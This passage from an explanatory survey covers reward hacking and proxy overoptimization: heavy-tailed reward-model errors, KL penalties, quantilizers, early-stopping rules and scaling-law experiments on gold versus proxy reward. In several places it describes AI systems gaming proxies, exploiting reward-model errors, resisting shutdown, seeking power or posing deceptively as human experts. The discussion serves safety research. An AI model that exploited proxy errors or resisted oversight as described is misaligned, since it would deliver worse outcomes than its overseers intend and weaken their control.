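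The fall happens because large power-law errors tend to overshoot the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and an error above a given level exceeds it by two-thirds of that level on average. An answer worth 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and those that pass score about 16 on average. A worthless answer needs an error of at least 10, and those that pass score about 16.7 on average. Among the answers that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average.

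A proxy that tracks the true objective closely in ordinary cases can still fail under mild selection if its errors follow a power law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed instead, their formula suggests that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

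The effect of the error's tail depends on how heavy it is relative to the true value's tail. If the true value has the heavier tail, the highest scores come mostly from answers that are exceptionally good, and the correlation between score and true value among those answers approaches 1. Even when the error has the heavier tail, problems can appear only under very strong selection. In one example with small power-law errors and a power-law true value, they began only at about the top one in four million answers.

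### Why a KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed error

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, hoping to keep the policy close to answers the reward model can judge. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed.

Consider a policy that copies the base policy almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer that the proxy overrates by more than t points. To raise its average score by 100, it needs to do this with probability 100/t. If the base policy does it with probability p, the divergence is roughly (100/t) × log[(100/t) / p]. A larger t makes these answers rarer under the base policy, but the new policy also needs them less often:

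| Size of the error, t | Divergence if p = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if p = e⁻ᵗ (border case) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1.8 nats | about 100 nats |
| 1 million | about 0.003 nats | about 100 nats |
| 1 billion | about 0.000005 nats | about 100 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains its 100 points with almost no divergence. At an error size of a million, its divergence is about 1/200 of best-of-4's. With a normal tail, the divergence needed would grow as t increased.

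According to the theorem, if the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any chosen proxy score with as little divergence from the base policy as one likes. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves it almost at the base policy's level. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty on divergence.

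Training may never find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think both the proxy score and the divergence would more likely keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target. Once the proxy score is high, the policy can raise it further at the same divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its other answers get worse. In experiments reported in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), gold reward under a KL penalty rose and then collapsed when the proxy reward was heavy-tailed.

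Capping the reward prevents the problem but can create another. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward would give a trading agent no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses. Tails also still matter under a cap because, according to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), the key property of a bounded proxy is how densely answers cluster near its maximum score.

### The tails of real reward models

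Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for written texts were both roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but written texts are a better guide to what a policy would produce.

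Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence they found scored only about 2 points above a typical text, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points on average.

These results suggest that current reward models do not have the heavy tails that make a KL penalty fail, but the evidence is limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the researchers measured the tail of the reward rather than the tail of its error. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future rewards may have heavier tails, since many real-world quantities do.

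### When the error depends on the true value

Independent, light-tailed error cannot explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error was not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

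Independence between the proxy's error and the true value is the least realistic assumption in these proofs. When a proxy omits a feature that competes for resources, it overrates states in which that feature has been depleted, and a human judge may overrate an answer because it is misleading. Kwa and colleagues accept the objection but reply that their theorem about the KL penalty under heavy-tailed error does not need independence. Their reassuring theorems about light-tailed error do need it, and the obvious ways to weaken the assumption fail.

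Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average, and is exact for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores all come from the answers with noisy scores, so expected true value stops growing. They put its limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the best of these answers are the most likely to get a very high score.

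The same proxy becomes harmful if the noise instead affects only answers between two and three standard deviations *below* average. The highest scores then all come from those answers, and expected true value falls to −2. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the harm can be unlimited. In their construction, the error has the same average and variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes, so stronger optimization selects ever worse ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption and gives a case in which maximizing the proxy minimizes the goal.

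El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system to show how such errors might arise. Users gradually come to prefer whatever they have been watching, and the proxy underestimates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy's correlation with true user satisfaction was 0.8. But the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the example as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

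### Errors that are harmless or helpful in training

Selection considers only the final scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the path that training takes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models. In their simplest case, training pushes each answer up or down at a rate equal to:

(its current probability) × (its proxy reward − the current average proxy reward)

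This makes two kinds of error mostly harmless. The first is misjudging how far below average an answer scores, because training pushes the answer down either way. The second is overrating, even greatly, an answer that the base policy almost never gives, because the push on such an answer is tiny. But the overrated answer is guaranteed to be harmless only if its starting probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a long one.

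Some proxy errors help training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. At first, training pushes the mediocre answer up about 90 times as fast as the best one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, and then it moves towards the best one very slowly. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. For the same reason, moderately overrating a bad answer is harmful, since training can stall on that answer even though the proxy ranks the best one first.

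The proof assumes exact gradients, a single question and answers that do not affect one another. If a mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may not hinder learning the best one. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea by training a real language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one if it got half credit for each, but could learn both if only complete success was rewarded. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

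### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe no matter how a system optimizes it. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, this proxy is unhackable, because whenever one set of clean rooms earns more reward than another, it is at least as good for the owner. Rewarding only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic then earns more than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

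The two-room proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A 10% chance of cleaning the attic earns 0.1 points and always cleaning the kitchen earns none, but the owner would much prefer the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

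Useful unhackable proxies exist over a finite set of policies if the policies differ in enough ways. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to the original theorem. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the available policies or the optimization, or else stop relying on reward functions.

This is compatible with the proofs that optimizing an imperfect proxy can help without limit, because they answer a different question. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, even if training would never move from one to the other. A proxy with independent normal noise is hackable in this sense, yet selecting harder on it always helps on average. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. For example, it hardly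 matters that a dishwashing robot's proxy would undervalue a solution to climate change, because the robot is unlikely to come across one.

A less strict test compares only the policy before training with the policy after it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable over those two policies. This rules out ending with lower true reward than at the start, but true reward can still peak and then decline during training.

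### What makes one proxy better than another

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it picks the better of two answers. Shang and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts success by training four small language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true objective. They also tested a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes about answers scoring below the language model's average. This version usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

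Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a proxy works under strong optimization, because it counts all answers equally, while optimization concentrates on the few that the proxy scores highest. The proxy needs to order those answers correctly. Light-tailed error makes this more likely because huge overestimates are rare, but it is not enough if the proxy gives moderate overestimates mainly to bad answers.

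The amount of optimization can therefore determine which of two proxies is better. Suppose proxy A has normal noise with the same variance as the true value. Proxy B is perfect except that it gives the highest possible score to one answer in 10,000, chosen at random. Under best-of-64, selecting with B yields the best answer more than 99% of the time, while selecting with A yields 71% of the possible gain. Under best-of-60,000, selecting with B almost always yields one of the wrongly scored answers and is no better than choosing at random, while selecting with A still yields 71% of the possible gain. The two are equally good at about 3,500 draws. A test of B on 2,000 typical answers would have about an 82% chance of finding no mistakes.

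## What restraint guarantees and what it needs to know

A proxy's worst errors can be too rare for testing to find, so some researchers look for limits on optimization that work even when nobody knows where the errors are. The best known is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person would take on the same task, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, where the actions keep their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always choosing the trusted action with the highest proxy score.

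### How a quantilizer limits risk

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. If the action falls outside the top fraction, Q(a) is zero. If it falls inside, the quantilizer divides D(a) by q, so that the remaining probabilities add up to one. (An action on the cutoff gets somewhat less.) In every case:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now give each action a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative. Expected cost is the sum of each probability times its cost, so it also rises by a factor of at most 1/q:

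Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

*New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's results by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives examples of the bound. Choosing from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of following the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% has one at most 100 times as high. The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so people don't need to know which actions are costly.

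For example, if one trusted action in a million is disastrous and q is 0.01, the risk is at most one in 10,000 per choice. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent choices the chance of at least one disaster can reach about 63%, compared with about 1% if the actions were drawn directly from the trusted distribution.

The quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any method that gives this kind of protection. A method that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution breaks the bound if that action carries all the hidden harm. The quantilizer scores highest within this cap because it raises the top-scoring actions all the way to the cap and drops the others.

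A limit on KL divergence protects much less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the trusted distribution, but another policy with the same divergence could take the one-in-a-million disastrous action about 38% of the time. Best-of-n can only choose an action it has drawn, so it makes no action more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same risk bound as the quantilizer with q = 0.01, with a slightly lower average proxy score.

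### What the proxy still decides

A better proxy raises the expected value of a quantilizer's choices but doesn't change the risk bound, which depends only on q and the trusted distribution. Suppose the true value of trusted actions is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and q is 0.01. With a perfect proxy, the quantilizer's choices are on average 2.67 points better than the average trusted action. With a proxy whose noise has the same standard deviation as the true value, they are 1.88 points better, and with a useless proxy they are no better. In all three cases, the risk bound is 100 times the trusted distribution's risk.

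People can also use a better proxy to reduce the risk. With the perfect proxy, choosing from the top 7.5% is enough to gain 1.88 points, and the bound on the risk falls from 100 times to about 13. The actual risk may be far below the bound if the proxy gives disastrous actions low scores.

When a proxy has a few extreme errors, choosing at random among high-scoring options can do much better than maximizing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that can move to any state in one step, where the observed reward is false in at most two states. The paper proves that an agent that maximizes observed reward may settle in a false state. With 100 states, it may earn 0.01 per step when 1 was available. But the paper's assumptions ensure that at least 10 states have an observed reward above 0.9. An agent that picks one of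 those at random and stays there has at least an 80% chance of avoiding the false ones, so it can expect at least 0.72 per step.

### Finding a distribution to trust

Nobody can write down a complete distribution of safe actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, suggests instead training a model on human text and asking it how a good person would accomplish the task. But the model might describe the plan of someone who mistakenly thinks they are good. Asking how an extremely capable person would do it makes the plans more useful but also more dangerous, and if the model is sampled enough times, it might produce the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert.

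*Quantilizers and Generative Models* also argues that a quantilizer is dangerous to the extent that it is powerful. The cap on rare disasters applies equally to rare successes. If one human attempt in a billion would solve a scientific problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would solve it in at most one attempt in 10 million. It also has to draw about 100 actions for each one it takes.

One commenter replies that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than direct optimization, but not safer than the model it starts from. It suits tasks that people already come close to accomplishing. The commenter suggests reducing the computation by training a second model on the selected actions, and is more worried that the original distribution would be unsafe than about the computation. Another proposal is to feed the selected actions back into the model so that its ordinary behaviour gradually improves. This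 weakens the guarantee, because two rounds at q = 0.01 can make an action 10,000 times as likely as it was originally.

### When the trusted policy is only an imitation

A policy can stay close to a model that imitates people and still act very differently from people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a simple case. If people never take a certain action and the imitator occasionally does, a policy that copies the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from people.

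Optimization makes such errors matter. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out much, so it gives some probability to things that people would never do. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the observed behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. "Act like a person until event E, then maximize the reward" takes only slightly longer to describe than "act like a person". Until E happens, both descriptions fit the data equally well, so the imitator cannot learn to reject the first.

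If the extra instructions take 100 bits, an agent can switch to maximizing the reward with a total divergence of about 100 bits, or 69 nats. This total doesn't grow with the number of later actions, so over a million of them it averages less than 0.0001 nats per action. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event, which determines how much divergence is safe, grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

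No computer can run this ideal imitator, so the experiment used Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student and also served as the base policy for an agent that played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, but its divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty student reply counted as neutral and earned half a point, and many fit into one conversation. The agent used most of its allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which more silence was likely under Mixtral itself.

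GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that occurs about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers fall silent in this way even that often, so the 10-nat agent had probably diverged more from human teachers than from Mixtral. The experiment shows that an agent can switch an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small divergence. The agents taught badly but did nothing worse, and the result does not confirm the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple.

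A quantilizer that uses an imitator makes the imitator's errors at most 1/q times as often as the imitator does. If the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous that people would never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of doing it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. If three models put an action at 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the person. The agent needs help less often over time. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, and a system that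 stays this close to people gives up some of what a superhuman system could do.

### Costs that compound over many steps

Repeated small risks add up, but the problem is more serious when a disaster requires several steps. Suppose it takes three unusual actions in a row, each of which a person would take 1% of the time. A person would take all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each action separately could take all three every time, because its cap lets it make each action up to 100 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

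Ranking whole plans instead of single actions solves this problem, because the factor of 1/q then applies only once. The three-step disaster happens in at most one plan in 10,000. Ranking plans need not take too much computation. For decision problems with a finite number of states, *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

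Ranking whole plans also leaves less room for improvement. If a quantilizer can make a 100-step plan at most 100 times as likely, and it spreads that increase evenly across the steps, each step becomes only about 5% more likely. A long project may therefore need either a very small q, which weakens the risk bound, or a trusted distribution that already produces good plans fairly often.

Limits on how far each action may depart from a base policy have a similar weakness. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy on each action, but glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. With no limit, true reward was about −599,000. With the best KL limit on individual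 actions, it was about −73,000, close to the base policy's. Limiting how far the overall mix of situations and actions could differ from the base policy's raised it to about −48,000.

### Hidden benefits and a test of the guarantee

The quantilizer's bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so an action can turn out worse than its proxy score but never better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without this assumption, when large hidden benefits can make a dangerous distribution look safe. Suppose 1% of trusted actions have a hidden loss of 1,000, another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000, and the rest have no hidden effect. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones, losing 100 points per choice on average.

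Carey proves that some guarantee remains if hidden benefits have a known upper limit, though the guarantee weakens as that limit rises. If both hidden benefits and hidden losses can be unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization, depending on the numbers.

Carey tested quantilizers by training them to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In all three tasks, agents that simply maximized the proxy scored highly on it but did badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game, even though pinball was the only task that met the conditions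 for the guarantee.

One possible reason is a shortage of data. The robot task had 3,835 demonstrations, but pinball had only 380, so the top 1% of pinball games was about four games. A remark in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, still describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

### A mild optimizer with a bad goal

Some critics think the strength of optimization matters less than the goal. An agent that wants only a modest number of paperclips might still resist people who try to switch it off. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that agents need not be maximizers to have such tendencies. In their Pac-Man example, the possible outcomes are dying, reaching a cherry and reaching an apple. A player who picks one at random is more likely to survive than die, because two of the three outcomes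 require survival. They extend this counting argument to many kinds of agents that people can direct towards different goals.

Turner and Tadepalli analyse a quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 starts instead from a distribution based on human behaviour, and people would try to seize control of a company's computers in one case in a billion, the quantilizer does so in at most one case in 10 million.

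MIRI gives a similar reply to the objection that a mild optimizer might build a powerful one to do its work. Building a maximizer may be a good way to reach a modest goal, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if doing so is rare in the trusted distribution. This reply is weaker when the trusted distribution describes the behavior of AI engineers, who build powerful optimizers as part of their job.

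The cap also doesn't prevent harm that people already do fairly often. If people skip a safety check 1% of the time and the proxy rewards skipping it, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can skip it every time. Quantilizers protect best against disasters that are extremely rare in ordinary behaviour, so someone who expects a bad goal to cause harm through common actions still needs a better proxy.

### When to stop optimizing

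Early stopping needs no trusted distribution of safe actions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to work out when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces in many dimensions. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and moving in that direction raises the reward.

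The angle between a proxy's direction and the true objective's then measures the proxy's quality. At zero degrees, the two rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the shape also increases the true objective. Eventually the policy reaches a face and cannot continue straight, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true objective. Each face it meets can turn it further from the proxy's direction, so the true objective becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

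Suppose people know that the true objective lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the least favourable true objective is at an angle φ + θ to the policy's movement. It keeps rising as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that cos φ is greater than sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy's current gain per unit of distance, as a share of its maximum possible gain, people can measure it without seeing the true objective. The rule is therefore to stop when:

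(proxy gain per unit of distance) / (maximum possible gain) < sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, people should stop when the proxy is rising at half its maximum rate. If θ is 10 degrees, they can continue until it is rising at 17% of that rate, and with a perfect proxy they never need to stop. If θ is large enough, the rule guarantees that they stop before the true objective starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the rule has the best worst-case result of any stopping point on the same path, as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps falling along that path.

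They tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states, using proxies that ranged from close to the true objective to nearly unrelated. Across 30,400 data points, the true objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The early-stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's type and size. It tended to lose less when θ was small.

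The loss is high because the rule stops as soon as any true objective within the angle would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. In the roughly 80% of cases with no decline, stopping early could not help. These frequencies depend on how the researchers generated the environments and proxies, so they are weak evidence of how often language models would show a decline.

### Knowing how good the proxy is

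The stopping rule fails if people underestimate θ. In the worst case, the true objective then falls as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data behind the proxy, or by asking experts to judge some outcomes directly. Chill optimization does not require an estimate in advance, but people have to notice when true value starts to fall. The theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that light optimization can help but gives no stopping point.

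Laidlaw and colleagues replace the angle with the correlation r between the proxy and the true objective, measured on the base policy's ordinary behaviour. They prove that the new policy is better than the base policy if:

(gain in proxy score) > √(1 − r²) × √χ²

The gain is in standard deviations of the proxy score under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the policy has moved, but penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. The condition is closely related to the early-stopping rule. If r is the cosine of θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ, so in both cases the proxy's gain per unit of distance has to stay above sin θ. Laidlaw and colleagues measure distance differently and compare the policy with its starting point, while the early-stopping rule checks each further step.

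*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true objective that has a given correlation r with the proxy. The resulting policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and more consistent results across a wide range of correlations. But developers must still supply r and a base policy. The method also has no information about situations the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

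A quantilizer's risk bound requires a trusted distribution and some idea of how often that distribution leads to disaster, but no estimate of r or θ. The bound only limits harm, so a quantilizer can still do worse on average than the distribution it started from. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives how good the proxy must be to rule this out. If proxy scores are normally distributed, choosing from the top 10% is certain to be an improvement only if the correlation is above about 0.81, and choosing from the top 1% only if it is above about 0.96.

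## Experiments that measure how much optimization a proxy can bear

Stopping at the turning point requires knowing roughly where it is. To find it by experiment, researchers must measure the true objective repeatedly as optimization increases, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced those judgements with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores served as the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from that model and used them as proxies.

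The policies were GPT-3 models already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions, and most had 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of the policies' answers and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Since the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track the gold reward throughout.

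One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge" and best-of-100 picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado answer at 0.90 and the sponge answer at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48.

### Two laws for the gold reward

Results for single prompts were erratic, but the averages followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the base policy. Gao and colleagues fitted one law for each method:

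Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors bring it back down. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal failure, while ordinary noise in the proxy lowers α.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found these formulas by trying several on its data and did not derive them from a theory. It chose the best-of-n law using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the law then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

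The best-of-n law can also be written as αd − βd², which has a slope of α − 2βd. The slope is zero at the turning point, so:

d = α/2β and R = α²/4β

As an illustration, suppose α is 1. With β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d is 2, which is 4 nats, or about best-of-150. A better proxy with β = 0.125 has a peak of 2 at 16 nats, or about best-of-24-million:

| Divergence | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.125 |
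|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 nats | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 nats | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 nats | 0 | 2.00 |
| 25 nats | −1.25 | 1.88 |
| 64 nats | −8.00 | 0 |

The two proxies hardly differ under light optimization. At 16 nats, the better proxy peaks, while the weaker one has lost its entire gain. The better proxy also fails eventually, but only at four times the divergence at which the weaker one does. Developers can benefit fully from the better proxy only if they can reach 16 nats, and drawing 24 million answers per question to get there is impractical.

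For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold reward at that point is βd. Small changes in β now have a large effect. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the turning point from 7.4 nats to 20.1 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

### What moves the turning point

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, and β fell as the reward model grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak for a reward model from its size.

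Above about 2,000 comparisons, more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

A KL penalty did not move the turning point. Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of various strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far each policy was from the base policy. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

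Later work supports the finding about proxy size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and used each in the same training recipe. It measured the results on public benchmarks instead of with a gold reward model. The largest reward model led to the best style-corrected scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The language model raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but its answer lengths were much more stable with the largest. The largest reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, but the choice of reward model made almost no difference to coding.

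In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment for creative writing. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, provided the gold preferences. They expressed quality as an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses as in chess. With judges that answered directly, a policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak rating of 1,488 using a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 using an 8-billion one and 1,719 using a 14-billion one. Among judges that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

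It is less clear which feature of a larger proxy makes it better. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with equal losses on held-out comparisons would withstand equal optimization, whatever their size and training data, and found weak support for this. In a clear exception, Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but judges that answered directly produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. But one reasoning judge was also a better proxy partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, than it was later, at 82.3%.

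One of their comparisons shows that the value of a better proxy can depend on stopping optimization in time. A policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, higher than the peak with the untrained version of that judge. By step 460, its rating had fallen to 501, while the policy trained with the worse proxy, the untrained judge, was at 542.

### Retraining the proxy along the way

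A policy gradually moves away from the kinds of answers its reward model has seen. Developers can respond by collecting comparisons of the policy's current answers and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. They divide a total distance d into k equal stages, each with a new proxy, and assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Each stage contributes (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)], so all k stages give:

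R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain from retraining is therefore βd log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from a single proxy peaks at 1.36, at d = 2.72. Covering the same total distance with four proxies would give a gain of 3.24. If each proxy were optimized to its own peak, k proxies would give k times the gain of one.

That cannot continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of stages. The formula also leaves α unchanged, so retraining does not recover the gain lost to ordinary noise.

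*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that, in simulations with a gold reward model, overoptimization shrank with each round of RLHF as the proxies became more accurate. But the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained. Restarting from the base policy in each round was the most robust approach, though it left less freedom to optimize.

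Retraining can even make the proxy worse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy generates the data for its next reward model, and that standard training doesn't account for this influence. If the policy learns to give a type of bad answer that the reward model overrates, most of the new data will consist of such answers, and Gauthier and colleagues show that training on them can reinforce the error. In their small-scale tests, this was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true objective. Gao and colleagues' estimate leaves out this problem because it assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last.

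### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

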